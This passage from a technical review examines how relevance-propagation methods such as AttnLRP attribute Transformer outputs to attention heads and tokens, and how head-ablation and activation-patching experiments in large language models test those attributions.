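When LRP was run all the way down to the pixels, masking the highest-ranked pixels first had nearly the same effect as masking the lowest-ranked first, so the ranking contained almost no information. LRP did far better when it stopped at the last attention layer, the one closest to the output. The full method of Chefer and colleagues did best, but combining attention weights across layers, without relevance or gradients, came fairly close.

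### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues started from Gradient×Input and looked for the places where it breaks conservation. Layer normalisation is one. The attention head is the other, and for it they derived

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $x_i$ are the tokens the head reads from, $x'_j$ the tokens it updates, $y_j$ its outputs, $q_{:j}$ the matching scores for output $j$, and $f$ the model's output. The last term is a covariance, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is zero only if the matching scores are unrelated to what the tokens contain, which is unlikely because the head computes the scores from the tokens.

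Suppose a head attends to two tokens with contents of 4 and 0 and matching scores of 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 2.92. If this output is the logit itself, its relevance is also 2.92, but Gradient×Input passes down a total of 4.50. With the two scores swapped, the output is 1.08 and the total passed down is −0.50. The error depends on which token gets more attention, so relevance can be too high below one head and too low below another. Ali and colleagues warn that some heads may be over- or underrepresented as a result.

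Their repair is to treat the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as constants. The head then computes an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the example of 0.5 times 4, the value gets all of the relevance and the attention weight gets none, so no relevance has to cross the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same rule had worked best for LSTM gates, where the signal got all the relevance of a product.

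Ali and colleagues also treat the denominator of layer normalisation as a constant. For the input (3, 0, 0), the first output entry is then 0.71 × (3 − 1), where 1 is the mean. The mean comes entirely from the 3, so the 3 gets all of that entry's relevance. In code, one marks the attention weights and the denominators as constants and runs Gradient×Input as usual. This took 0.012 seconds per movie review sentence, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient×Input, because it computes fewer gradients.

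The first test compared the sum of the relevance scores with the model's output on movie reviews and handwritten digits. With the repaired method, the sum nearly matched the output, and the small deviations probably came from bias terms. With unmodified Gradient×Input on the digits, the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

They then tested the rankings on nine datasets. For text, they started with a sentence of only "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones, starting with the most relevant. For molecules and digits, represented as graphs, they added nodes to an empty graph. The better the ranking, the faster the probability of the correct class should rise. The table gives the area under this probability curve for four of the datasets.

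| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets | Molecules (BACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention repair only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation repair only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both repairs | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

The two repairs together gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the layer normalisation repair. On average, the two together raised the score by 0.055, the normalisation repair alone by 0.049, and the attention repair alone by 0.009. On IMDB and BACE, the attention repair alone was slightly worse than no repair.

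The attention repair mattered more in a second test, where Ali and colleagues removed the least relevant tokens first and measured how far the logits moved. On SST-2, the error was 2.10 with Gradient×Input, 1.78 with the normalisation repair and 1.56 with both repairs. But the attention repair alone slightly increased the error on three of the nine datasets.

These experiments are good evidence that the combined method ranks input tokens well. They don't test head scores, since Ali and colleagues never removed a head. The implementation was also incomplete. Arras and colleagues note that it used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and kept ordinary gradients for the activation functions of the feed-forward blocks.

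### No credit for choosing where to look

Holding the attention weights constant has a drawback. For example, given the prompt "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Rome. The city where Anna lives is", an early head might copy information about "Anna" to the last token, and a later head might use it in its query to find "Oslo". The later head then passes on the content of "Oslo", and the model answers correctly.

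Under the rule of Ali and colleagues, the later head's relevance flows to "Oslo" through the value path. None goes to the query, so the early head and the second "Anna" receive no relevance for their role in the search, even though replacing that "Anna" with "Ben" would change the answer to "Rome". The early head may still receive some relevance by other routes, for example if its output also feeds directly into the logit. But a head that only influences where later heads attend receives zero relevance, however much the answer depends on it.

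LSTM gates had the same problem, but it is more serious in a Transformer, where finding the right token is a large part of what attention does. The error is also always in the same direction, so averaging over more prompts will not remove it. A low score under this rule is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant. A high positive score is more informative, because it means the head supplied content that fed into the answer.

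An analyst who uses this rule to find the heads a model needs will miss some of them, even if giving all the relevance to one factor is as legitimate a way to divide a product as any other. The rule also gives queries and keys zero relevance by construction, so it cannot be used to study them. Assigning them relevance requires propagating it through the softmax without letting it explode.

### What this means for the 2019 scores

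In the 2019 study, relevance passed through other attention layers before it reached an encoder head. How much damage this did depends on how Voita and colleagues treated the attention weights in those layers, which they do not state in their paper.

If Voita and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, they were in effect using Ali and colleagues' rule three years before it was published. In that case relevance did not double, but heads that mainly influence where higher layers attend scored too low. If the weights received relevance, it also had to pass through the softmax, which could produce very large values. Voita, Sennrich and Titov later described the 2019 scores as using the ε-rule, which would have limited those values, but the formulas in the 2019 appendix contain no ε.

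Normalising the scores within each layer would have hidden some errors but not others. Suppose a higher attention layer passes down a relevance of 4 through its values, with 3 going to head 1 and 1 to head 2, and the doubling error sends another 4 down through the queries and keys. If this extra relevance divides in the same way, the heads get 6 and 2, and their shares are still 75% and 25%. If it all goes to head 2, because that head supplies the information for the queries, the heads get 3 and 5, and head 2 now ranks above head 1, with 62.5% of the relevance to head 1's 37.5%.

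The second case seems more realistic, since there is no reason to expect the heads that supply content to also steer attention. It is also unclear which ranking is wrong. Head 2 may deserve credit for steering, but not because an arithmetic error counts the same relevance twice. All of this is inference from the formulas, and the size of any distortion in the published scores is unknown.

The distortion was probably not extreme. Scores of $10^{15}$ would have dominated any average, and the rare-word head would then have been unlikely to stand out in all four models. A smaller, systematic bias is harder to rule out.

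In the ImageNet experiment by Chefer and colleagues, LRP maps were useful at the last attention layer and nearly useless at the pixels, which suggests that relevance deteriorates as it crosses more layers. That would again make the 2019 scores least reliable in the lowest encoder layer. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment used an image classifier rather than a translation model, and relevance had to travel further to reach the pixels than to reach an encoder head.

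In the same experiment, Chefer and colleagues also ran LRP to the last attention layer twice, once for the class the model predicted and once for the correct class. These classes differ whenever the model is wrong, but the results were identical to two decimal places. They concluded that LRP gave practically the same map for either class. If head scores behaved like this, they would measure how active a head is in general, not what it contributes to a particular word. Their LRP formula for this comparison keeps only positive contributions, whereas the 2019 scores kept both signs and may have been more specific. Recomputing the 2019 scores for the second-ranked word at each step, and then again with the attention weights held constant, would show how much the ranking of heads depends on the word and how much on the rule.

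## Propagation rules built for attention, 2024 and 2025

The 2022 fix kept relevance stable by sending none of it to queries and keys. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, whose rules send relevance through a head's queries and keys as well as its values, without doubling it or letting it explode.

These rules come from approximating each operation near a reference point as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, as in deep Taylor decomposition. The rule for each operation depends on which reference point is chosen and whether the constant keeps its share of the relevance or that share is divided among the inputs.

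### Equal shares for a product

When a network multiplies 2 by 3, the slope is 3 for the first factor and 2 for the second. Each factor times its slope is 6, so the linear approximation of the product is 6 + 6 − 6, with a constant of −6. Dividing the constant equally between the factors leaves 3 for each, which is half of the product. With $N$ factors, each gets $1/N$ of the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each one's contribution. If a missing factor counts as 0, the product stays at 0 until the last factor is added, so that factor contributes the whole product. Each factor is last equally often, so they all get equal shares.

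The equal split depends on using 0 for a missing factor. Zero is a natural choice for a missing value but less so for a missing attention weight, since a head with no preference between two tokens gives each a weight of 0.5. If a head gives a weight of 0.881 to a token with a value of 4, and a missing weight counts as 0.5 and a missing value as 0, the weight gets 22% of the product and the value gets 78%. The equal split is therefore a reasonable convention, but it does not follow from the network itself. Splitting gate products equally had also done no better than chance in the 2019 deletion test on LSTMs.

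A head adds up many products of weights and values. AttnLRP first uses the ε-rule to divide the output's relevance among these products, then halves each product's share:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight from token $j$ to token $i$, $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value, and $O_{jp}$ is the same entry of the head's output for token $j$. The formula for a value is the same except that the sum runs over the updated tokens $j$. The 2 in the denominator prevents the doubling.

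### A softmax that absorbs relevance

The relevance of the attention weights now has to pass through the softmax to reach the matching scores. For this step, Achtibat and colleagues use the current scores as the reference point and let the constant keep its share. If $x_i$ are the scores, $s_i$ the attention weights and $R'_i$ the relevance of those weights, then

$$R_i=x_i\Bigl(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Bigr)$$

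For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0. The first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.24, and the second gets 0. The constant absorbs the remaining 0.76, which is not propagated further.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because part of each weight does not come from the scores. With two tokens, for example, each weight would be 0.5 even if both scores were 0. They compare this part to the bias of an ordinary neuron, which also keeps some relevance. The rule is also stable because a score of 0 always gets a relevance of 0, so the next step never divides a large relevance by a score of 0.

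The comparison with a bias explains only some of the loss. In the example, the weight would be 0.5 without the scores, which is 57% of its actual value of 0.881, but the constant absorbs 76%. The difference comes from the error of the linear approximation, which grows as attention becomes sharper. With scores of 10 and 0, the first weight is almost exactly 1 and the scores account for about half of it, yet the rule passes on only 0.0005 of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that relevance vanishes when softmax saturates like this, but point out that the values still receive their half.

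The relevance passed to a score can also be larger in magnitude than the relevance that arrived. If the second weight has all the relevance in the first example, the first score receives −1.76. The negative sign makes sense because the higher first score draws attention away from the second token, but the constant must then receive 2.76 to keep the total at 1.

The rule is also sensitive to changes that do not affect the head's output. Raising both scores by 10 leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the scores' relevance goes from 0.24 and 0 to 1.43 and −1.19. The total stays at 0.24, so the effect is far milder than the explosions under the identity rule, but large positive and negative values that nearly cancel can still reach the layers below.

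Layer normalisation is simpler because, with the zero vector as the reference point, changing one entry does not affect the normalised value of any other. Each output entry then has a single input and passes all its relevance to that input. This has the same effect as holding the denominator constant, so Achtibat and colleagues derived a rule that had previously been a practical fix.

### One attention layer, step by step

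Suppose a layer has two heads and outputs a single number. Head A gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119 to two tokens with values of 4 and 0, so its output is 3.52. Head B and the residual connection each add 1.76, which brings the total to 7.04. The layers above have assigned that total a relevance of 4.

| Step, going backwards | Rule | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of heads and residual connection | ε-rule | Head A 2, head B 1, residual connection 1 |
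| Head A, weights times values | ε-rule, then equal split | First token's weight 1, first token's value 1 |
| Head A, softmax | Linear approximation with a constant | First token's matching score 0.24, constant 0.76 |
| Head A, query times key | ε-rule, then equal split | Query 0.12, first token's key 0.12 |

The head scores come from the first row, before the relevance divides between attention weights and values. Head A scores 2 whether or not the attention weights are treated as constants. The attention rule affects only the layers below, which receive 1.24 from head A under AttnLRP and 2 under the constant-attention rule.

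This partly solves the problem of heads that only influence where later heads attend. In the example about Anna and Oslo, the early head that supplied "Anna" to the later head's query can now receive relevance through that query. But when a search succeeds, the later head tends to put nearly all its attention on one token, here "Oslo". The softmax then absorbs almost all the relevance, and the early head again gets almost no credit.

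Raw AttnLRP scores may be too low for heads in lower layers whose output reaches the answer through several later heads. A head with very sharp attention passes on only half of its relevance, so a path through three such heads keeps about an eighth. Relevance that flows through the residual connection does not shrink in this way. This effect follows from the formulas, and its size in real models would depend on how much relevance flows through each path.

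### Scoring every head in one backward pass

In their 2025 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues proved that one backward pass is enough to compute all these relevances. The idea is to change how the network computes gradients without changing its output. For a product of $a$ and $b$, the code computes

$$\hat z=0.5\,ab+[0.5\,ab]_{\text{constant}}$$

The result is still $ab$, but the gradient treats the second half as a constant, so each factor gets half its usual gradient. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives half the product's relevance. The softmax rule is already the same as Gradient×Input, so it needs no change. For normalisation, the code holds the denominator constant.

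After the backward pass, the relevance of any unit is its value times its modified gradient. For a head, the score is

$$R_h=\sum_i z_i^h\cdot\widetilde{\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i^h}}$$

where $f$ is the chosen logit, $z_i^h$ is the head's output for token $i$, the dot is a dot product and the tilde marks the modified gradient. Like the 2019 relevance scores, this resembles the gradient measure of Michel and colleagues, but AttnLRP also changes the gradient at products, normalisation steps and activation functions.

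Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so removing them one at a time to test each takes 512 forward passes per prompt, while LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. Scoring each token of an answer separately still takes one backward pass per token. A single backward pass can start from several answer tokens, but it returns only the sum of their scores.

LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, lists the method's computation as constant with respect to the number of layers. This holds only if computation is counted in forward passes, as Achtibat and colleagues do, because each pass takes longer in a deeper model. Memory is a tighter limit, since LRP has to keep the network's internal values for the backward pass. Storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest makes memory grow with the square root of the number of layers, but requires a second forward pass. Even so,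 AttnLRP ran out of memory on LLaMA 2-70B with longer prompts, on a machine with 160 GB of graphics memory. Methods that change one input token at a time could handle the full 4,096 tokens, but they need a forward pass for every token.

Arras and colleagues found their version 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT at the time, which computed each rule explicitly. LXT now also offers an efficient version, and the explicit one is described as slow in its documentation. According to the same documentation, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

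### What the faithfulness tests measured

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing input tokens with zero vectors, one after another, and averaging the model's logit over all the steps. They did this once from most to least relevant token and once in the reverse order. The faithfulness score is the second average minus the first, so a higher score means a better ranking. They used 4,000 text samples for each language task and 3,200 images, in which they replaced pixels.

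| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB reviews | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Attention weights times gradients, combined across layers | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| Constant attention, ε-rule | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| Constant attention, γ-rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP did best in all three columns, but its attention rules accounted for only part of the improvement. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the constant-attention rules with their own in stages. On Wikipedia, new rules for attention raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and new rules for the feed-forward blocks then raised it to 10.93. In LLaMA 2, the feed-forward blocks also contain a product, because one set of values gates another. AttnLRP splits the relevance of this product equally too, whereas the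 baseline treated the gate as a constant.

The attention rules mattered even less in the image model. Most of the gain came from using the γ-rule, which reduces noise, in convolutional and feed-forward layers. With the ε-rule everywhere, AttnLRP scored 2.79, only slightly above the constant-attention method. When both methods used the γ-rule, their scores differed by 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend holding attention constant in image models when speed matters. They also had to tune γ, and the best values may differ for other models and datasets.

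These experiments change the input but do not remove heads. Suppose two heads in the same layer both attend to "Oslo" and pass all their relevance to it. If the method swapped their scores, the relevance of "Oslo" would stay the same, so the experiments could not detect the error. Better token rankings make it more plausible that the method propagates relevance sensibly through the model, but they do not directly validate the head scores.

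Achtibat and colleagues intervened on feed-forward neurons, rather than attention heads, in one model, Phi-1.5. The model completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP picked out a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This is weak evidence for the relevance score, because amplifying the sweets neuron could produce such text whether or not the cold neuron mattered, and the example covers only a few neurons.

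### Different winners in different models

Arras and colleagues used a grammatical test in which the correct evidence is easier to identify. In a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be plural to agree with "keys", although the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. For each type of model, they collected about 28,500 such sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one misleading noun between subject and verb. They computed relevance for the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms and checked whether it fell on the subject.

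The table shows the percentage of cases in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), traces contributions through attention but not back through the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | Constant attention | AttnLRP | Plain gradient | Random |
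|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 68.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| BERT-large | – | 56.0 | 64.1 | 55.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 57.9 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 27.5 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly best in the Llama models, but in both GPT-2 models it did worse than the simpler constant-attention rule. Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The gated feed-forward blocks may help AttnLRP in Llama, but they cannot explain the difference between BERT and GPT-2, since neither has them. An analyst choosing rules for head scores therefore can't assume that the best rule for one model family will be best for another. The test assumes that a model finds the right verb form from the subject. If a model partly relied on another clue, a faithful explanation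 would score lower for showing it.

The constant-attention results in this comparison come from a complete implementation. The 2022 implementations omitted the LRP rules for the feed-forward blocks, and the first implementation for a whole Transformer that Arras and colleagues know of dates from 2023. The omission matters for activation functions such as GELU, which BERT and GPT-2 use. For an input of 1, GELU's output is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08, so propagating relevance with the ordinary gradient increases it by 29%. Relevance passes through many feed-forward blocks before it reaches the lower heads, so results from the early versions do not fully represent the 2022 rules.

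### Rules for operations instead of modules

Each new architecture also requires programming work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes LXT as relying on a modified copy of every supported model. The paper's alternative, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so a model built from operations that already have rules needs no code of its own.

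The main obstacle is that deep learning software stores only the values it needs for gradients. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software discards $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the terms. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation at such a step and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then completes the postponed calculation.

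DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including language, image and speech models. In a test that hid parts of images, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on ViT-B-16. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with AttnLRP's 0.96 GB.

Coverage only means that a rule exists for each operation. The tie with AttnLRP does not test the new softmax rule, because Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in that experiment and sent relevance only through the multiplication of weights and values. Their example rule for addition would also be a poor choice for head scores. Like the rescaling by Chefer and colleagues, it splits relevance according to absolute size, so a head that works against the result loses its negative sign.

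### Relevance for word order

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting LRP* that all these methods neglect position. LRP traditionally assigns relevance only to the tokens. But attention alone does not register word order, so Transformers also need a positional encoding. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. LLaMA instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so matching scores reflect the distance between tokens.

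Leaving out the relevance of position vectors at the input breaks conservation. For example, if an entry is the sum of 3 from the token and 1 from its position, and has a relevance of 2, the ε-rule gives 1.5 to the token and 0.5 to the position. Bakish and colleagues found that position accounted for between 9% and 22% of the relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image Transformer.

For positional encodings inside attention, Bakish and colleagues construct a small model whose queries and keys are zero and whose values are a constant. Its attention scores depend only on the distance between the two tokens, and existing LRP rules give both tokens a relevance of 0, which they call unfaithful. Arguably, 0 is the correct relevance for the words, since changing them would not change the output. The example also leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to 1. The output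 would then be the same constant at any distance, so position would not matter either.

Their own method treats each token and its positions in all the layers as one input. It gives half of the relevance of rotated queries and keys to the rotation. It then adds up the positive relevance of the token and of its positions across layers and discards the negative relevance, so the final map no longer conserves relevance.

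The improvements over AttnLRP were mostly modest. When tokens were restored from most to least relevant, the area under the curve for LLaMA 2-7B on movie reviews rose from 0.779 to 0.796. For LLaMA 3-8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-token prediction. Position relevance alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, above AttnLRP. In the image models, the new method was better at identifying unimportant regions, but it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the tests that masked the most relevant pixels first.

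When positive relevance was not collected separately in every layer, the score on movie reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Pooling positive relevance across layers may therefore explain part of the improvement, which is hard to credit to position alone. Bakish and colleagues also report a 51% reduction in error for Tiny-LLaMA, but their table gives that result for position relevance alone, while the combined method reduced the error by 39%.

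The objection matters less for head scores than for maps of the input. Position vectors enter before the first layer, so LRP divides relevance between them and the tokens only after it has scored every head. With rotated queries and keys, LRP makes this division inside a head, but below the point where an analyst reads the head's score. A head that always attends to the previous word therefore already gets full credit for what it contributes. But if the rotation takes half of the relevance of the queries and keys, less reaches the layers below. In the worked example, the query would pass down 0.06 instead of 0.12, further reducing the credit for earlier heads that helped head A find the right token.

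## Mapping heads in large language models, 2024 to 2026

With AttnLRP, a single backward pass can score every attention head in a large language model. Kahardipraja and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on AttnLRP, used it in 2025 to study how models answer questions. A model can take an answer from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. The study distinguished in-context heads, which contribute mainly when the answer comes from the prompt, from parametric heads, which contribute mainly when it comes from training.

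The study covers three models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 1,024 heads each, and Gemma-2-9B, with 672.

### Questions with a false passage and with none

Kahardipraja and colleagues used passages that contradict what the model learned in training, because when the two agree, it is hard to tell which one produced the answer. In their example, a passage describes Mike Tyson as a New York firefighter, and the model is asked what he has worked as. It can only get "firefighter" from the passage and "boxer" from training.

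The open-book prompts came from NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 search-engine questions with Wikipedia passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. For these prompts, the study computed each head's relevance to the false answer. The closed-book prompts had no passage. For these, the study kept only the questions that the model answered correctly and computed each head's relevance to the correct answer.

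A head's score for an answer $y$ is the positive relevance of its output, summed over all tokens $i$ and all entries $k$ of the output vector. The difference between the average open-book and closed-book scores then ranks the heads:

$$R^h(y)=\sum_i\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\,R(z_{i,k}^h\mid y)\bigr) \qquad\qquad D_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\bigl[R^h(y_{\text{false}})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\bigl[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\bigr]$$

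The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. $D_h$ can rank heads across the whole model because, unlike the 2019 scores, it is not normalised within each layer.

The list ranks heads by how much their contribution changes between the two settings, which is not the same as how much they contribute. Three invented heads show the difference:

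| Head | Open-book score | Closed-book score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Head A would count as an in-context head and head B as a parametric head. Head C would appear on neither list, even though it contributes most in both settings. Heads like C probably exist. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), which used gradients instead of LRP, found "general-purpose" heads that help translation models with several relations between words.

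### The effect of dropping negative relevance

Counting only positive relevance gives a head with +5 in one entry and −4 in another a score of 5, although its net relevance is 1. It also makes the score depend on the length of the prompt. Suppose a head's output has a relevance of +0.01 in one entry and −0.01 in another at every token. The head scores 0.2 on a closed-book prompt of 20 tokens and 2 on an open-book prompt of 200 tokens. The difference of 1.8 makes it look like an in-context head, although its net relevance is 0 on both prompts. This effect follows from the formula, but its size in the three models is unknown.

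Setting negative values to 0 also hides which heads lower a token's logit. When the passage calls Tyson a firefighter, a head that promotes "boxer" may also lower the logit of "firefighter", but it gets the same score as a head that had no effect.

### Removing the selected heads

Kahardipraja and colleagues tested the lists by setting the activations of the selected heads to zero. They measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's response, because these models tend to answer in long sentences.

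In Llama 3.1, in-context heads were removed for open-book questions and parametric heads for closed-book questions. Removing 20 heads lowered recall by 13.86% to 63.84%, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt, and removing 100 lowered it by 44.26% to 68.66%. Removing randomly chosen heads barely affected the answers. The heads were selected using NQ-Swap alone, but removing them also lowered recall on TriviaQA, so the selection does not just reflect one dataset. The trends were similar in Mistral and Gemma.

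This is much better evidence for relevance scores than the 2019 pruning experiments provided, because the models had no chance to adapt and the choice of heads made a large difference.

They also compared their ranking with one based on attention weights, which is used to find retrieval heads. *DySCO* (2026) describes these as heads that concentrate their attention on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads from the attention-based ranking.

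The ratio of 20 to 100 probably overstates the advantage. According to *DySCO*, retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads, which would be at most 51 in Llama 3.1. About half of the 100 heads on the attention-based list may therefore have had little to do with retrieval. The in-context list also covers more functions, since a head can help with an open-book question without attending to the answer. The comparison is good evidence that ranking heads by their attention to the answer misses many important ones. However, it does not show that LRP is needed to find them, because the only other baseline was random selection. A ranking by gradients or by direct contributions to the logit might have done as well.

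Removing Llama's parametric heads barely changed its performance on open-book questions, and slightly improved it when the passage was false. That makes sense if these heads push the model towards the answer it learned in training. Llama did noticeably worse on closed-book questions, which come without a passage, when its in-context heads were removed, so the label "in-context" is too narrow. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question itself, which is part of every prompt.

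### Splitting relevance between the question and the answer

To test this, they divided each head's relevance according to the tokens it draws on. AttnLRP gives relevance to every attention weight $A_{ij}^h$, which links a source token $j$ to an updated token $i$. Adding up the positive values over all updated tokens gives a score for each source token:

$$\rho_j^h=\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,R(A_{ij}^h\mid y)\bigr)$$

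A head's task score is the sum of $\rho_j^h$ over the question's tokens, and its retrieval score is the sum over the answer's tokens in the passage. The heads with the highest task scores are called task heads, and those with the highest retrieval scores retrieval heads.

Suppose a head's output has a relevance of 4 for "firefighter", with 3 coming from that word in the passage and 1 from the question. AttnLRP passes half of each part to the attention weights, so the head has a retrieval score of 1.5 and a task score of 0.5. Another head with 0.2 from the passage and 3.6 from the question would have scores of 0.1 and 1.8. A head can appear on both lists if both of its scores are high, because each list ranks heads by score rather than by the share of the head's relevance.

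These scores measure which tokens' content a head passed on, weighted by how much that content supported the answer. They don't measure how the head computes its attention weights, even though they use the relevance of those weights. Under the equal split, an attention weight and the value it multiplies get the same relevance, so adding up the relevance of a source token's values would give the same score, apart from differences in which negative numbers are dropped.

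In Llama 3.1, most of the top 40 task heads and top 40 retrieval heads were also among the strongest in-context heads. In Mistral and Gemma, some task heads had a negative $D_h$, meaning they contributed more without a passage. These results fit the idea that task heads handle the question, and they help explain why removing in-context heads also harms closed-book answers.

### Moving a question from one prompt to another

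If task heads represent the question, their outputs should be able to make a model answer a question that is not in its prompt. Kahardipraja and colleagues tested this with function vectors. Earlier work usually defined a function vector as a sum of average head outputs that represents a task. They instead used the output of a single head at the last token of one prompt, and copied it into the same head while the model processed a different prompt.

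The researchers collected the date of birth, birthplace, education and occupation of 4,255 notable people and had Llama write a short biography of each. They gave a model one biography with a question, such as where the person was educated, and saved the outputs of 40 task heads. They then gave the model another biography with no question and inserted the saved outputs at the last token and at every token it generated. When the saved outputs came from the education question, Gemma responded to a biography of Tim Berners-Lee with "He studied at The Queen's College."

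The table shows recall in percent, averaged over the four questions. The last column uses only task heads that were also strong in-context heads.

| Model | Random heads | 40 task heads | Task heads that are also strong in-context heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.00 | 94.75 | 84.75 |
| Mistral | 9.50 | 88.50 | 68.75 |
| Gemma 2 | 7.50 | 88.00 | 58.00 |

Task heads far outperformed random heads, which is strong evidence that the outputs of task heads encode the question. But the strongest in-context heads do not encode all of it. For the date of birth, Gemma's recall was 99% with all 40 task heads and 22% with the restricted set.

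Kahardipraja and colleagues also amplified the inserted outputs, by a factor of 2 in Llama and Mistral and 3 in Gemma, because weaker outputs did not reliably change the response. The experiment therefore shows what these outputs can make a model do, but not how much the heads contribute at their usual strength. Similar heads appear to matter in normal use. In ablations on 12 language models, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found that heads whose outputs encode a task account for most of a model's ability to learn from a few examples in its prompt, particularly in larger models.

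### Moving facts about a person

In a similar experiment, Kahardipraja and colleagues took the outputs of 50 parametric heads as the model read an unfinished statement about one person, such as "Linus Torvalds was born in", and inserted them into a question about someone else. When asked where Chris Carter had been educated, Gemma answered the University of Helsinki, where Torvalds studied. The statement was about Torvalds's birthplace, so the outputs must have carried more than the statement's next word.

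This worked much less reliably than moving a question. In Mistral, recall rose from 12.95% with random heads to 44.04%, and in Gemma it rose from 6.79% to 34.77%. The average gain over all three models was 30.41 percentage points, compared with 78.75 for task heads.

Kahardipraja and colleagues conclude that parametric heads contain relational knowledge, or facts that connect a person to places, dates and institutions. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that these heads carry such knowledge to the last token, since the facts might be stored in the feed-forward blocks and only pass through the heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues did not study the feed-forward blocks and leave open how these blocks interact with the heads.

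### Forcing heads to copy

For retrieval heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues changed the attention weights instead of the outputs. They inserted the title of a famous poem at a random place in a biography, asked no question, and forced the retrieval heads to attend to the title. To do this, they added 5 to the matching score of every token in the title, then multiplied the positive scores by 1,000.

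The softmax turns even a small difference between such large scores into an attention weight of nearly 1 for one token. For example, two title tokens with original scores of 1 and 2 end up with 6,000 and 7,000, so the second gets all the attention. This made the models copy the title one token at a time.

When 40 retrieval heads were changed, recall of the titles was 93.45% in Llama and 97.03% in Mistral, compared with 15.94% and 8.56% when random heads were changed. In Gemma, changing 30 retrieval heads gave 87.36%, compared with 3.89% for random heads. This is convincing evidence that retrieval heads copy whatever they attend to, even text that makes no sense in context. The intervention selected the text to attend to, so the experiment tests the heads' value path but not whether their query-key route can find the right text.

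### Tracing an answer to its source

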